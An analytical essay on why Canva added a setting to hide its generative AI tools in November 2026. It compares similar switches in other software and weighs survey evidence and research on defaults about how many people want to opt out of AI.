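In October 2026 Canva introduced Canva Craft, its model for making images and designs. The restructure came in early November. *Canva to restructure operations, affecting 22% of workforce as growth slows* (Betz, 2026) makes clear that not all of the 1,271 people affected lost their jobs, since some instead changed roles or were asked to relocate. The switch appeared two weeks after the restructure. The launch of Canva Craft the month before makes it unlikely that Canva was abandoning generative AI.

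### Canva's own reasons

Canva's practical reasons were requests from creators who wanted to work without AI and from users looking for human-made material. Each of the two settings addresses one of these requests.

Canva also gave a reason of principle. In the announcement, which Punto Informatico quoted in Italian, the company said that it was excited to keep extending what AI can do, and that there is something special about the time, care and creativity that go into making something of one's own.

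Both halves of that statement are probably sincere, and they don't conflict. A teacher may enjoy drawing a class timetable by hand and be glad to have a computer write the letter to parents. But the principle can't explain why Canva added the switch when it did, because time and care mattered just as much in 2023, when Canva gave individuals the AI tools without a switch.

User requests better explain why Canva introduced the switch when it did, but only if those requests had been increasing. Canva hasn't said how many people asked, when they asked or whether they were paying customers. "Users asked for this" could be true even if only a very small minority did, since one in a thousand of Canva's 265 million monthly users is 265,000 people.

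### What 38 billion uses can show

Canva's total of more than 38 billion uses invites the reader to conclude that nearly everyone is happy with its AI tools.

The figure does show heavy use, and the pace has probably increased. Canva had earlier put the total at more than 18 billion, apparently in mid-2025. If that date is right, people used the tools about 20 billion times in the next 16 months, or 1.25 billion times a month. That is roughly double the earlier average of 600 million a month, since the first 18 billion uses took about two and a half years from the arrival of generative AI in Canva.

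The 1.25 billion uses a month average between four and five for each of the 265 million users. But the total would be the same if a tenth of the users each used the tools about 47 times a month and the rest never used them.

It is also unclear what Canva counts as one use. Someone who asks for a picture of a choir, dislikes it and tries four more times may have added five to the total, although they liked one picture at most. Canva's terms have listed Background Remover among its AI products, so the total may include billions of cut-outs. Those would be evidence that people like Background Remover, which the switch leaves on.

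Rankings of popular AI services have a similar weakness. The investment firm a16z ranked Canva third in the world among generative AI products on the web by monthly active users, behind Google's Gemini. Many people open Canva just to edit the text on a template, and unless a16z excluded them, the ranking partly measures the popularity of templates.

None of these numbers measures how many people would prefer the tools to be hidden, because they include neither people who avoid AI nor people who have never noticed it.

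### Complaints from designers

The company's own account and a plausible change in its users' mood support the idea that Canva was responding to a backlash. In 2024 Canva's users seemed much less threatened by AI than professionals who used other creative software, according to *Canva's CEO on its big pivot to AI enterprise software*, the introduction to an April 2026 interview with Perkins. Most Canva users weren't designers and just wanted to finish their work. By 2026 many more people had strong feelings about AI.

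Earlier, during the 2025 dispute in Britain over AI and copyright, City AM reported that Canva's expansion into AI had complicated its image as a company that puts people first, and that layoffs at the company had caused wider unease about creative jobs. Canva depends on that image more than most software companies do, because it pays illustrators and designers for work in its library, which it then sells.

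No report shows customers leaving Canva over AI in numbers that would worry the company, and its growth slowed in 2026 because it held back AI features that people wanted. If complaints led Canva to add the switch, it was probably because they were persistent and easy to satisfy.

### The cost of running AI

Cost is the best documented of Canva's problems with AI. Before AI, the company spent very little on each free user, but then "the unit economics changed", as Obrecht put it in Bratton's article. Opening a template costs almost nothing, but generating a picture means running a large model on expensive chips every time, and a free user pays nothing towards it. Canva was developing cheaper models of its own, but they weren't ready when it launched its AI features.

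The likely savings from the switch are too small to explain why Canva built it. Suppose that each use of AI costs Canva one cent (an invented figure, since it hasn't published one). At 1.25 billion uses a month, it would spend $150 million a year. Now suppose that 2 percent of users turn the tools off. Most of them will be people who seldom used the tools, say a tenth as often as the average user. Total use would then fall by 0.2 percent, saving Canva $300,000 a year. It could save far more by lowering the monthly limits on the Free plan, or by leaving the tools off until a user asks for them.

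Cost helps explain why nobody at Canva had much reason to object. A Pro subscriber pays the same whether or not they generate anything, so one who turns the AI off and stays becomes slightly more profitable. Canva loses a chance to sell AI upgrades to people who hide the tools, but they were unlikely to buy them anyway.

### Competition

Competition is a better explanation for how much AI Canva built than for the switch. "If we're not going to disrupt ourselves, then we're going to be disrupted," Obrecht told Gordon. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can increasingly make pictures and designs, and investors have lowered their valuations of the companies this threatens. By April 2026 Adobe's shares had fallen by more than 30 percent in a year, and shares in Figma, which makes software for designing apps and websites, had fallen by almost 85 percent since it went public.

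That fear is a reason to add AI, but it could also be a reason to let users turn it off, since a chatbot can't easily copy an editor that works well without AI. However, no statement from Canva or report from inside the company suggests that anyone there planned this as a strategy.

Large companies are an even less likely target, because their administrators could already restrict AI and the November settings are for individuals. Canva does earn about $500 million a year from enterprise customers, and Forrester's *Canva Recasts Itself As An AI Platform For Enterprise Work* stressed how much such customers need reliability and approval steps.

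### Professional designers and clients who ban AI

Canva may have added the switch to win the trust of professional designers, the people most likely to object to generated pictures. It has been trying to attract them since it bought Affinity in 2024, and it made the Affinity software free in October 2025. This explanation is reasonable but has almost no direct evidence. Reports of the switch's announcement don't mention Affinity, and the free version of Affinity doesn't include Canva's AI tools.

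The same goes for clients who forbid AI. The clearest recent example, The New York Times's warning to its photographers about Photoshop, became public five days after Canva's announcement, so it can't have prompted it. Institutions such as UCSF restricted Canva's AI earlier, but through an administrator.

Freelancers are a better fit, because an illustrator on a Pro plan has no administrator and may have to assure a client that a job contains no generated images. Canva specified in the announcement that Background Remover and Magic Grab add no AI label, which matters mainly to people who have to show their work to somebody else. This suggests that Canva had freelancers in mind, though it may just have wanted fewer complaints about wrong labels.

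Canva's existing administrator controls probably made the decision easier, whatever the motive. They could already hide AI features from a member of a team, and a Free user is in some ways like a team with one member. If most of the engineering was done, even a modest number of requests could have been enough to justify the switch.

### How the press read it

Foley welcomed the switch with the words "Finally, someone's recognised the backlash", and Collins wrote that Canva had listened to its users. On this reading, Canva gave way to pressure the rest of the industry was still ignoring.

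Punto Informatico's headline called the switch a step back on AI, "more or less", since some AI tools remain. In the article, Ghidotti wrote that Canva had learned that not everyone wants or needs the technology, and judged the result a fair compromise, which suggests that Canva made a concession without changing course.

The second reading fits the record better. Canva released a new model in October, left generative AI on by default in November and said in the announcement that it would keep developing the technology. Foley is right that Canva acknowledged the objectors, and few companies of its size had done so as plainly, but this didn't require it to build any less AI.

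Stories about Canva's restructuring from the same month suggest a similar explanation. In *Canva's AI reckoning is forcing Melanie Perkins to rethink the company*, Hinchliffe (2026) described a public overhaul of how Canva operates. The "reckoning" in the title was about running a company in an age of AI. Ghidotti thinks forcing AI on people will backfire in the long run, and so expects other software makers to add similar switches soon.

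## Do people want such switches, and do they use them?

Many people say they want to be able to turn AI off, but few seem to do so when they can, judging by the best available figure. In the months after Mozilla added a switch for AI features to its Firefox browser, about 1 percent of users turned them all off. Canva doesn't appear to have published a figure for its switch, which was only about two weeks old at the start of December.

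### Switches in other software

Firefox had its switch nine months before Canva. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* announced it under almost the same name that Canva later used, for version 148, released on 24 February 2026. A setting called "Block AI enhancements" hides the browser's AI features and the pop-ups that advertise them. It also blocks AI features that Mozilla hasn't released yet. Unlike Canva's individual users, Firefox users can also choose separately whether to use translation, descriptions of images in PDFs, suggested tab groups, link previews and a sidebar chatbot.

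Adobe's switch in Acrobat, its PDF program, is closer to Canva's and has the same label, "Enable generative AI features". According to Adobe's *Turn off generative AI features*, the features are on by default. To turn them off, a user closes all open documents and clears the checkbox in the preferences. An administrator can also remove access for a whole team.

But Adobe didn't offer the same choice in Adobe Express, its closest equivalent to Canva. In June 2026 a user asked on Adobe's forum how to keep AI-generated pictures out of Express searches. Adobe's staff replied that users couldn't turn off AI content and features entirely (Connor29540996zllm, 2026, *Is there a way to disable AI generated assets*). Users can filter out AI-generated stock pictures, but they have to set the filter again for every search.

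Lucid, which makes software for diagrams and online whiteboards, lets administrators on team plans or higher disable its AI, but people with Free and Individual accounts can't. Optimizely, which sells marketing software, also leaves the decision to administrators. Optimizely's *Generative AI settings* describes one setting that covers the whole organisation but doesn't affect what the company calls machine learning features. Canva makes a similar distinction when it leaves Background Remover on.

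| Product | What a user or administrator can turn off | Default | Who decides | Does the choice last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canva | Generative tools, all together | On | Each Free or Pro user; administrators in managed accounts | Until the user reverses it; unclear for future tools |
| Firefox | All AI features, including future ones, or single features | Available, not blocked | Each user | Yes, across updates |
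| Adobe Acrobat | AI Assistant and smart suggestions | On | Each user; administrators can remove access | Unclear after updates |
| Adobe Express | AI-generated stock pictures in a search | Shown | Each user | No, the filter resets with each search |
| Lucid | Lucid's AI features | On | Administrators on team plans or higher | Unclear after updates |
| Optimizely | Generative AI across its products | On | Administrators | Only Optimizely's support staff can turn it back on |

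Updates matter less for Canva than for a program people install, since Canva can change its website at any time. It matters more whether the switch will also hide generative tools that Canva adds later. Mozilla promises this for Firefox. The name of Canva's setting suggests the same, but the early descriptions don't include such a promise, so users have reason to check again after a big launch.

According to Čitaković (2026), in *How To Turn On/Off Text and Image Generation in Windows 11*, the Windows 11 setting for generating text and images applies to features in apps such as Photos and Notepad, which are distinct from Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. Someone who wants no AI from Microsoft will probably need to change more than one setting. Photoshop may be even harder to control. The New York Times told its photographers to avoid the new version, which suggests that its photo editors didn't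 think changing the program's settings would be enough.

### Complaints from Lucid's users

Lucid built a switch for turning off its AI but doesn't offer it to individuals. In June 2026 a paying customer asked Lucid how to turn the AI off, calling it "invasive if not annoying". The discussion lasted almost two months (PAW, 2026, *Disable AI on individual account*). The customer asked whether they could upgrade, turn off the AI as an administrator and then downgrade again. Lucid's staff consulted the product team and replied that no workaround existed for Free or Individual accounts. The customer eventually hid the AI panels with an ad-blocking browser extension.

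Another user in the same discussion complained that Lucid had put the removal of a feature "behind a paywall". Charging to remove an AI feature is awkward for a company because it implies that people don't want the feature, which weakens the case for charging for the feature itself. Canva avoided this problem by making its switch free.

A teacher raised a more practical objection in a discussion started by another user, *Disable Lucid AI as an individual user* (Demogenes, 2026). The teacher said that many teachers use Lucid for class discussions without an enterprise account, and that students won't think of their own ideas if they can get them from the AI. The teacher had already spent days building lessons around the software. Canva's personal switch would only partly help such a teacher, because students with personal accounts would each have to turn the tools off too.

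These complaints come from a handful of people, so they can't show how common the wish is. But some people do want a switch for reasons other than a general dislike of AI. They want more room on the screen, fewer interruptions or students who think for themselves.

### Disliking AI and wanting a way out

Surveys measure at least three things that companies and journalists easily confuse: whether people dislike AI, whether they want to be able to refuse it, and whether they intend to turn it off in a program they use. The evidence that people dislike AI is the strongest of the three.

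*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted in February. Forty percent expected AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be negative, and 16 percent expected it to be positive. People were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31 percent expecting a negative effect and 23 percent a positive one. Yet 49 percent used chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, and 24 percent used them to create or edit images or videos.

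TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports a YouGov finding that 42 percent of British adults, and 55 percent of those aged 18 to 24, would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could. Another 22 percent of adults were undecided. But wanting to get rid of a technology is different from wanting to hide it in one program. Someone may think the world would be better without image generators and still use one because their competitors do.

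In June 2026 the polling company Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 British adults, and 42 percent said they deliberately limited how much AI they used. Some of them had a positive view of AI, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). Young adults were more likely than older people both to use AI regularly and to limit their use of it. The most common reasons for limiting it were concern about privacy, security and compliance (29 percent) and a preference for working the way they already did (22 percent). Canva's switch suits the second reason much better, since it isn't a privacy setting.

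In the same survey, 70 percent thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. This result comes closer to measuring whether people want a choice, but it doesn't show how many want to avoid AI.

The most direct evidence that people want a switch comes from a survey that YouGov ran for the technology site ZDNET and the research firm Aberdeen, apparently in early 2025. YouGov asked American adults whether they would stop using a product if they couldn't turn off or remove its AI assistant features. *Only 8% of Americans would pay extra for AI* reports that 31 percent said they would and another 38 percent said they might. eMarketer's *AI assistants face consumer skepticism, value concerns* reports that 71 percent of people in the same survey wouldn't pay extra for such features.

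If 31 percent of customers really left over the lack of a switch, most software companies would have added one long ago. Threatening to leave is easy in a survey, but a Canva user who left would have to learn another program and move or abandon years of designs. The question also wasn't about a specific product, so people may have imagined an intrusive assistant rather than a button in a menu. The answers are therefore good evidence that people value the option, but poor evidence of how many would leave.

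Few surveys ask people whether they would turn AI off. The market research firm Circana asked a fairly similar question when it surveyed American adults about AI on their devices. According to SlashGear's *New Report Shows Just How Few Users Actually Want AI*, 35 percent did not want it. Nearly two-thirds of these people said their devices already did everything they needed, and 59 percent were worried about privacy. The first group might not bother with a switch because they could ignore the features, but ignoring them may not be enough for people worried about privacy.

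None of these surveys was limited to designers or Canva users, and none asked about hiding generative tools in design software while keeping the editing tools. A professional illustrator has more reason than most people to object to generated pictures, but may also save more time by using them. The national figures don't show which matters more to illustrators.

### Polls that prove very little

A larger poll can be much less reliable than a smaller one. In February 2026, Android Authority's *New survey shows you really don't care about AI features* (2026) reported on a reader poll about AI on phones with just over 6,600 votes, more than the number of people Pew surveyed. But the poll had appeared in an article by a writer who had disabled an AI component on their own phone, and people who wanted to do the same had more reason than others to open the article and vote. More votes from that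 article's readers would not have reduced this bias. Pew recruits its panel to represent the whole adult population, including people who would never read about phone software.

Surveys by companies with something to sell have a different weakness, even when the sample is reasonable. The company chooses which questions to ask and which answers to put in the headline, and weighting can't correct for that. Shift, which makes a web browser, surveyed 1,448 Americans and weighted the answers by age, income, ethnicity, gender and region. PPC Land's *81% of consumers fear AI data access but daily use keeps climbing* reported that 53 percent thought AI improved their experience online. Shift's press release, which Agile Brand Guide published as *New Shift AI Consumer Survey Finds AI Adoption Is Surging*, stressed that consumers want control. Shift promotes its browser as customisable, so this result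 also helps promote its product.

### One percent of Firefox users

Mozilla's chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, admitted in August that "almost nobody used" the Firefox switch (*Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, 2026). About 1 percent of users had turned off all the AI, and 3 percent had turned off particular features. He had good reason to expect heavy use, because users reacted so angrily when he took the job and talked about bringing AI into the browser that Mozilla brought the switch forward.

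A company's figures about its own product need some caution, but Mozilla had little reason to invent ones this embarrassing. They may be somewhat too low, because Firefox users can refuse to share data about how they use the browser, and people who dislike AI may be especially likely to refuse. Enzor-DeMeo didn't explain how Mozilla arrived at the figures.

Firefox's AI was also fairly easy to ignore. TechSpot's *Firefox 148 rolls out promised AI kill switch* stated that all AI features were disabled by default in that version. heise online's *Firefox 148 brings central AI control and new web standards* said each feature could be available, enabled or blocked. An available feature is visible and ready to use, but the user still has to choose to enable it. The two accounts can both be true if most features were offered but did nothing until someone chose them. In that case, blocking the AI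 mainly removed the offers, and many people who disliked AI may have seen no need to do it.

If Canva's users behaved like Firefox's, 1 percent of its 265 million monthly users, or 2.65 million people, would use such a switch. Including the 3 percent who turned off particular Firefox features would bring the total to 10.6 million, if the groups don't overlap. But Canva's rate could easily be higher, because its users make things they may want to call their own, which gives them a reason to avoid generation that people reading web pages don't have. It could also be lower, because Firefox's users had just protested about AI and most Canva users haven't.

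Enzor-DeMeo wrote that most Firefox users found value in things like translation, and that they were more likely to turn off features closer to generative AI. This supports Canva's decision to hide generative features but keep Background Remover. Enzor-DeMeo suspects that people object partly to the act of creation itself. Translation doesn't fit that explanation well, because a translated page consists of newly written sentences. People may have kept it simply because it was useful.

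Enzor-DeMeo concluded that people care most about having a way out, even if they don't use it. This is plausible, and it would explain how 31 percent could say they would abandon a product without a switch while only 1 percent used the one in Firefox. But the low figure could equally mean that most people don't care. To tell which explanation is right, Mozilla would have to find out whether the switch made people, including those who never used it, trust or use Firefox more.

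### Why low use can hide demand

The share of users who turn off Canva's generative tools doesn't by itself show how many want to, because a user has to learn that the setting exists, find it and take the trouble to change it. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 users would prefer to hide the tools, but only 50 of them hear about the switch and half of those use it. Canva would record 25 people turning the tools off, or 2.5 percent, although 20 percent wanted them hidden. It would record the same rate if only 25 people wanted the switch and all of them used it.

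People also tend to keep the default option. *When and why defaults influence decisions*, a 2019 paper by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues, combined 58 studies that compared people who had to opt out of something with people who had to opt in. The studies had 73,675 participants in total. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68), with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83.

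If people's inclination to hide the AI tools follows a bell curve, and changing the default moves everyone by 0.68 standard deviations, then a tool that 20 percent of people hide when it is on by default would stay hidden for about 44 percent when it is off by default. The same calculation raises Firefox's 1 percent to only about 5 percent. An average default effect would therefore be too small to explain the gap between Firefox's 1 percent and the 42 percent of British adults who would abolish generative AI.

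That calculation probably underestimates the effect for a setting deep in a menu. In many studies of defaults, people saw the choice in front of them, such as a box already ticked on a form, but most Canva users will never open the page with the switch. If Canva hid the generative tools by default and kept the switch where it is, many people who would have enjoyed the tools might never find them.

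The effect also varied widely across the 58 studies. In most, people favoured the default, but several found no significant effect, and in two the effect went the other way. Defaults had a stronger effect on consumer decisions than on environmental ones. They also worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the way things already were. Canva users could easily see the AI tools in both ways, since Canva promotes them and they are already there.

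The average effect of 0.68 for defaults may be too high, because researchers publish striking results more readily than dull ones. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, and found an average effect of d = 0.43. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for this publication bias, the average fell to 0.04. That correction covers many kinds of nudges, including reminders and labels, so it doesn't directly replace the figure for defaults. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the corrected evidence was inconclusive.

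Defaults can still matter in software. The correction concerns an average over very different situations, and a setting that people have never heard of can affect them only through its default. But multiplying Canva's eventual rate of use by a number from the psychology literature would not give the true demand for the switch.

### Asking first or letting people opt out

An opt-in system would hide the generative tools until a user asked for them. The main argument for it is consent. Kate Devlin, one of the researchers behind the King's College London survey, argues that people need to be able to choose when AI is applied, how it interacts with them and how to opt out "where it matters". Canva leaves the tools on by default, so someone who has never heard of the switch hasn't agreed to them. People who don't want the tools also have to change a setting themselves.

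Firefox's Smart Window, a separate kind of window with a built-in assistant, uses a person's open tabs and browsing history only with their permission, according to Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox*. People who never open a Smart Window don't have to turn the assistant off.

Canva can reply that a visible button does little harm. Nobody has to click on Magic Expand, and a user whose photo is too narrow won't look for the tool without knowing it exists. Hiding every generative tool by default would take useful features from people who are happy with them, and they may be the majority. The Firefox figures support this argument, but less strongly than they first appear to, because people tend to keep defaults. Canva also has a commercial interest in showing the tools by default.

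It matters more when a company uses people's work than when it shows them a button. Canva apparently agrees, since it probably asks individual users before training AI on their designs. There is therefore a reasonable case for treating the hiding of AI tools differently, though that case is weaker for people who handle confidential text.

Canva could instead ask every user once, when they open the editor, whether to show or hide the generative tools, with a short explanation and neither answer already selected. Canva would then not have to guess what people want, and the answers would measure demand much better than use of a hidden setting can. But the question would interrupt every user. If each of 265 million users spent five seconds on it, the total would be about 368,000 hours, and some would pick an answer just to dismiss the question.

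Canva could reduce that burden by asking only a random sample of users, or by asking people the first time they open a generative tool. The second method would miss people who avoid the tools altogether, who are the most likely to want them hidden. A random sample of 10,000 users would be enough to estimate demand to within about one percentage point if nearly all of them answered.
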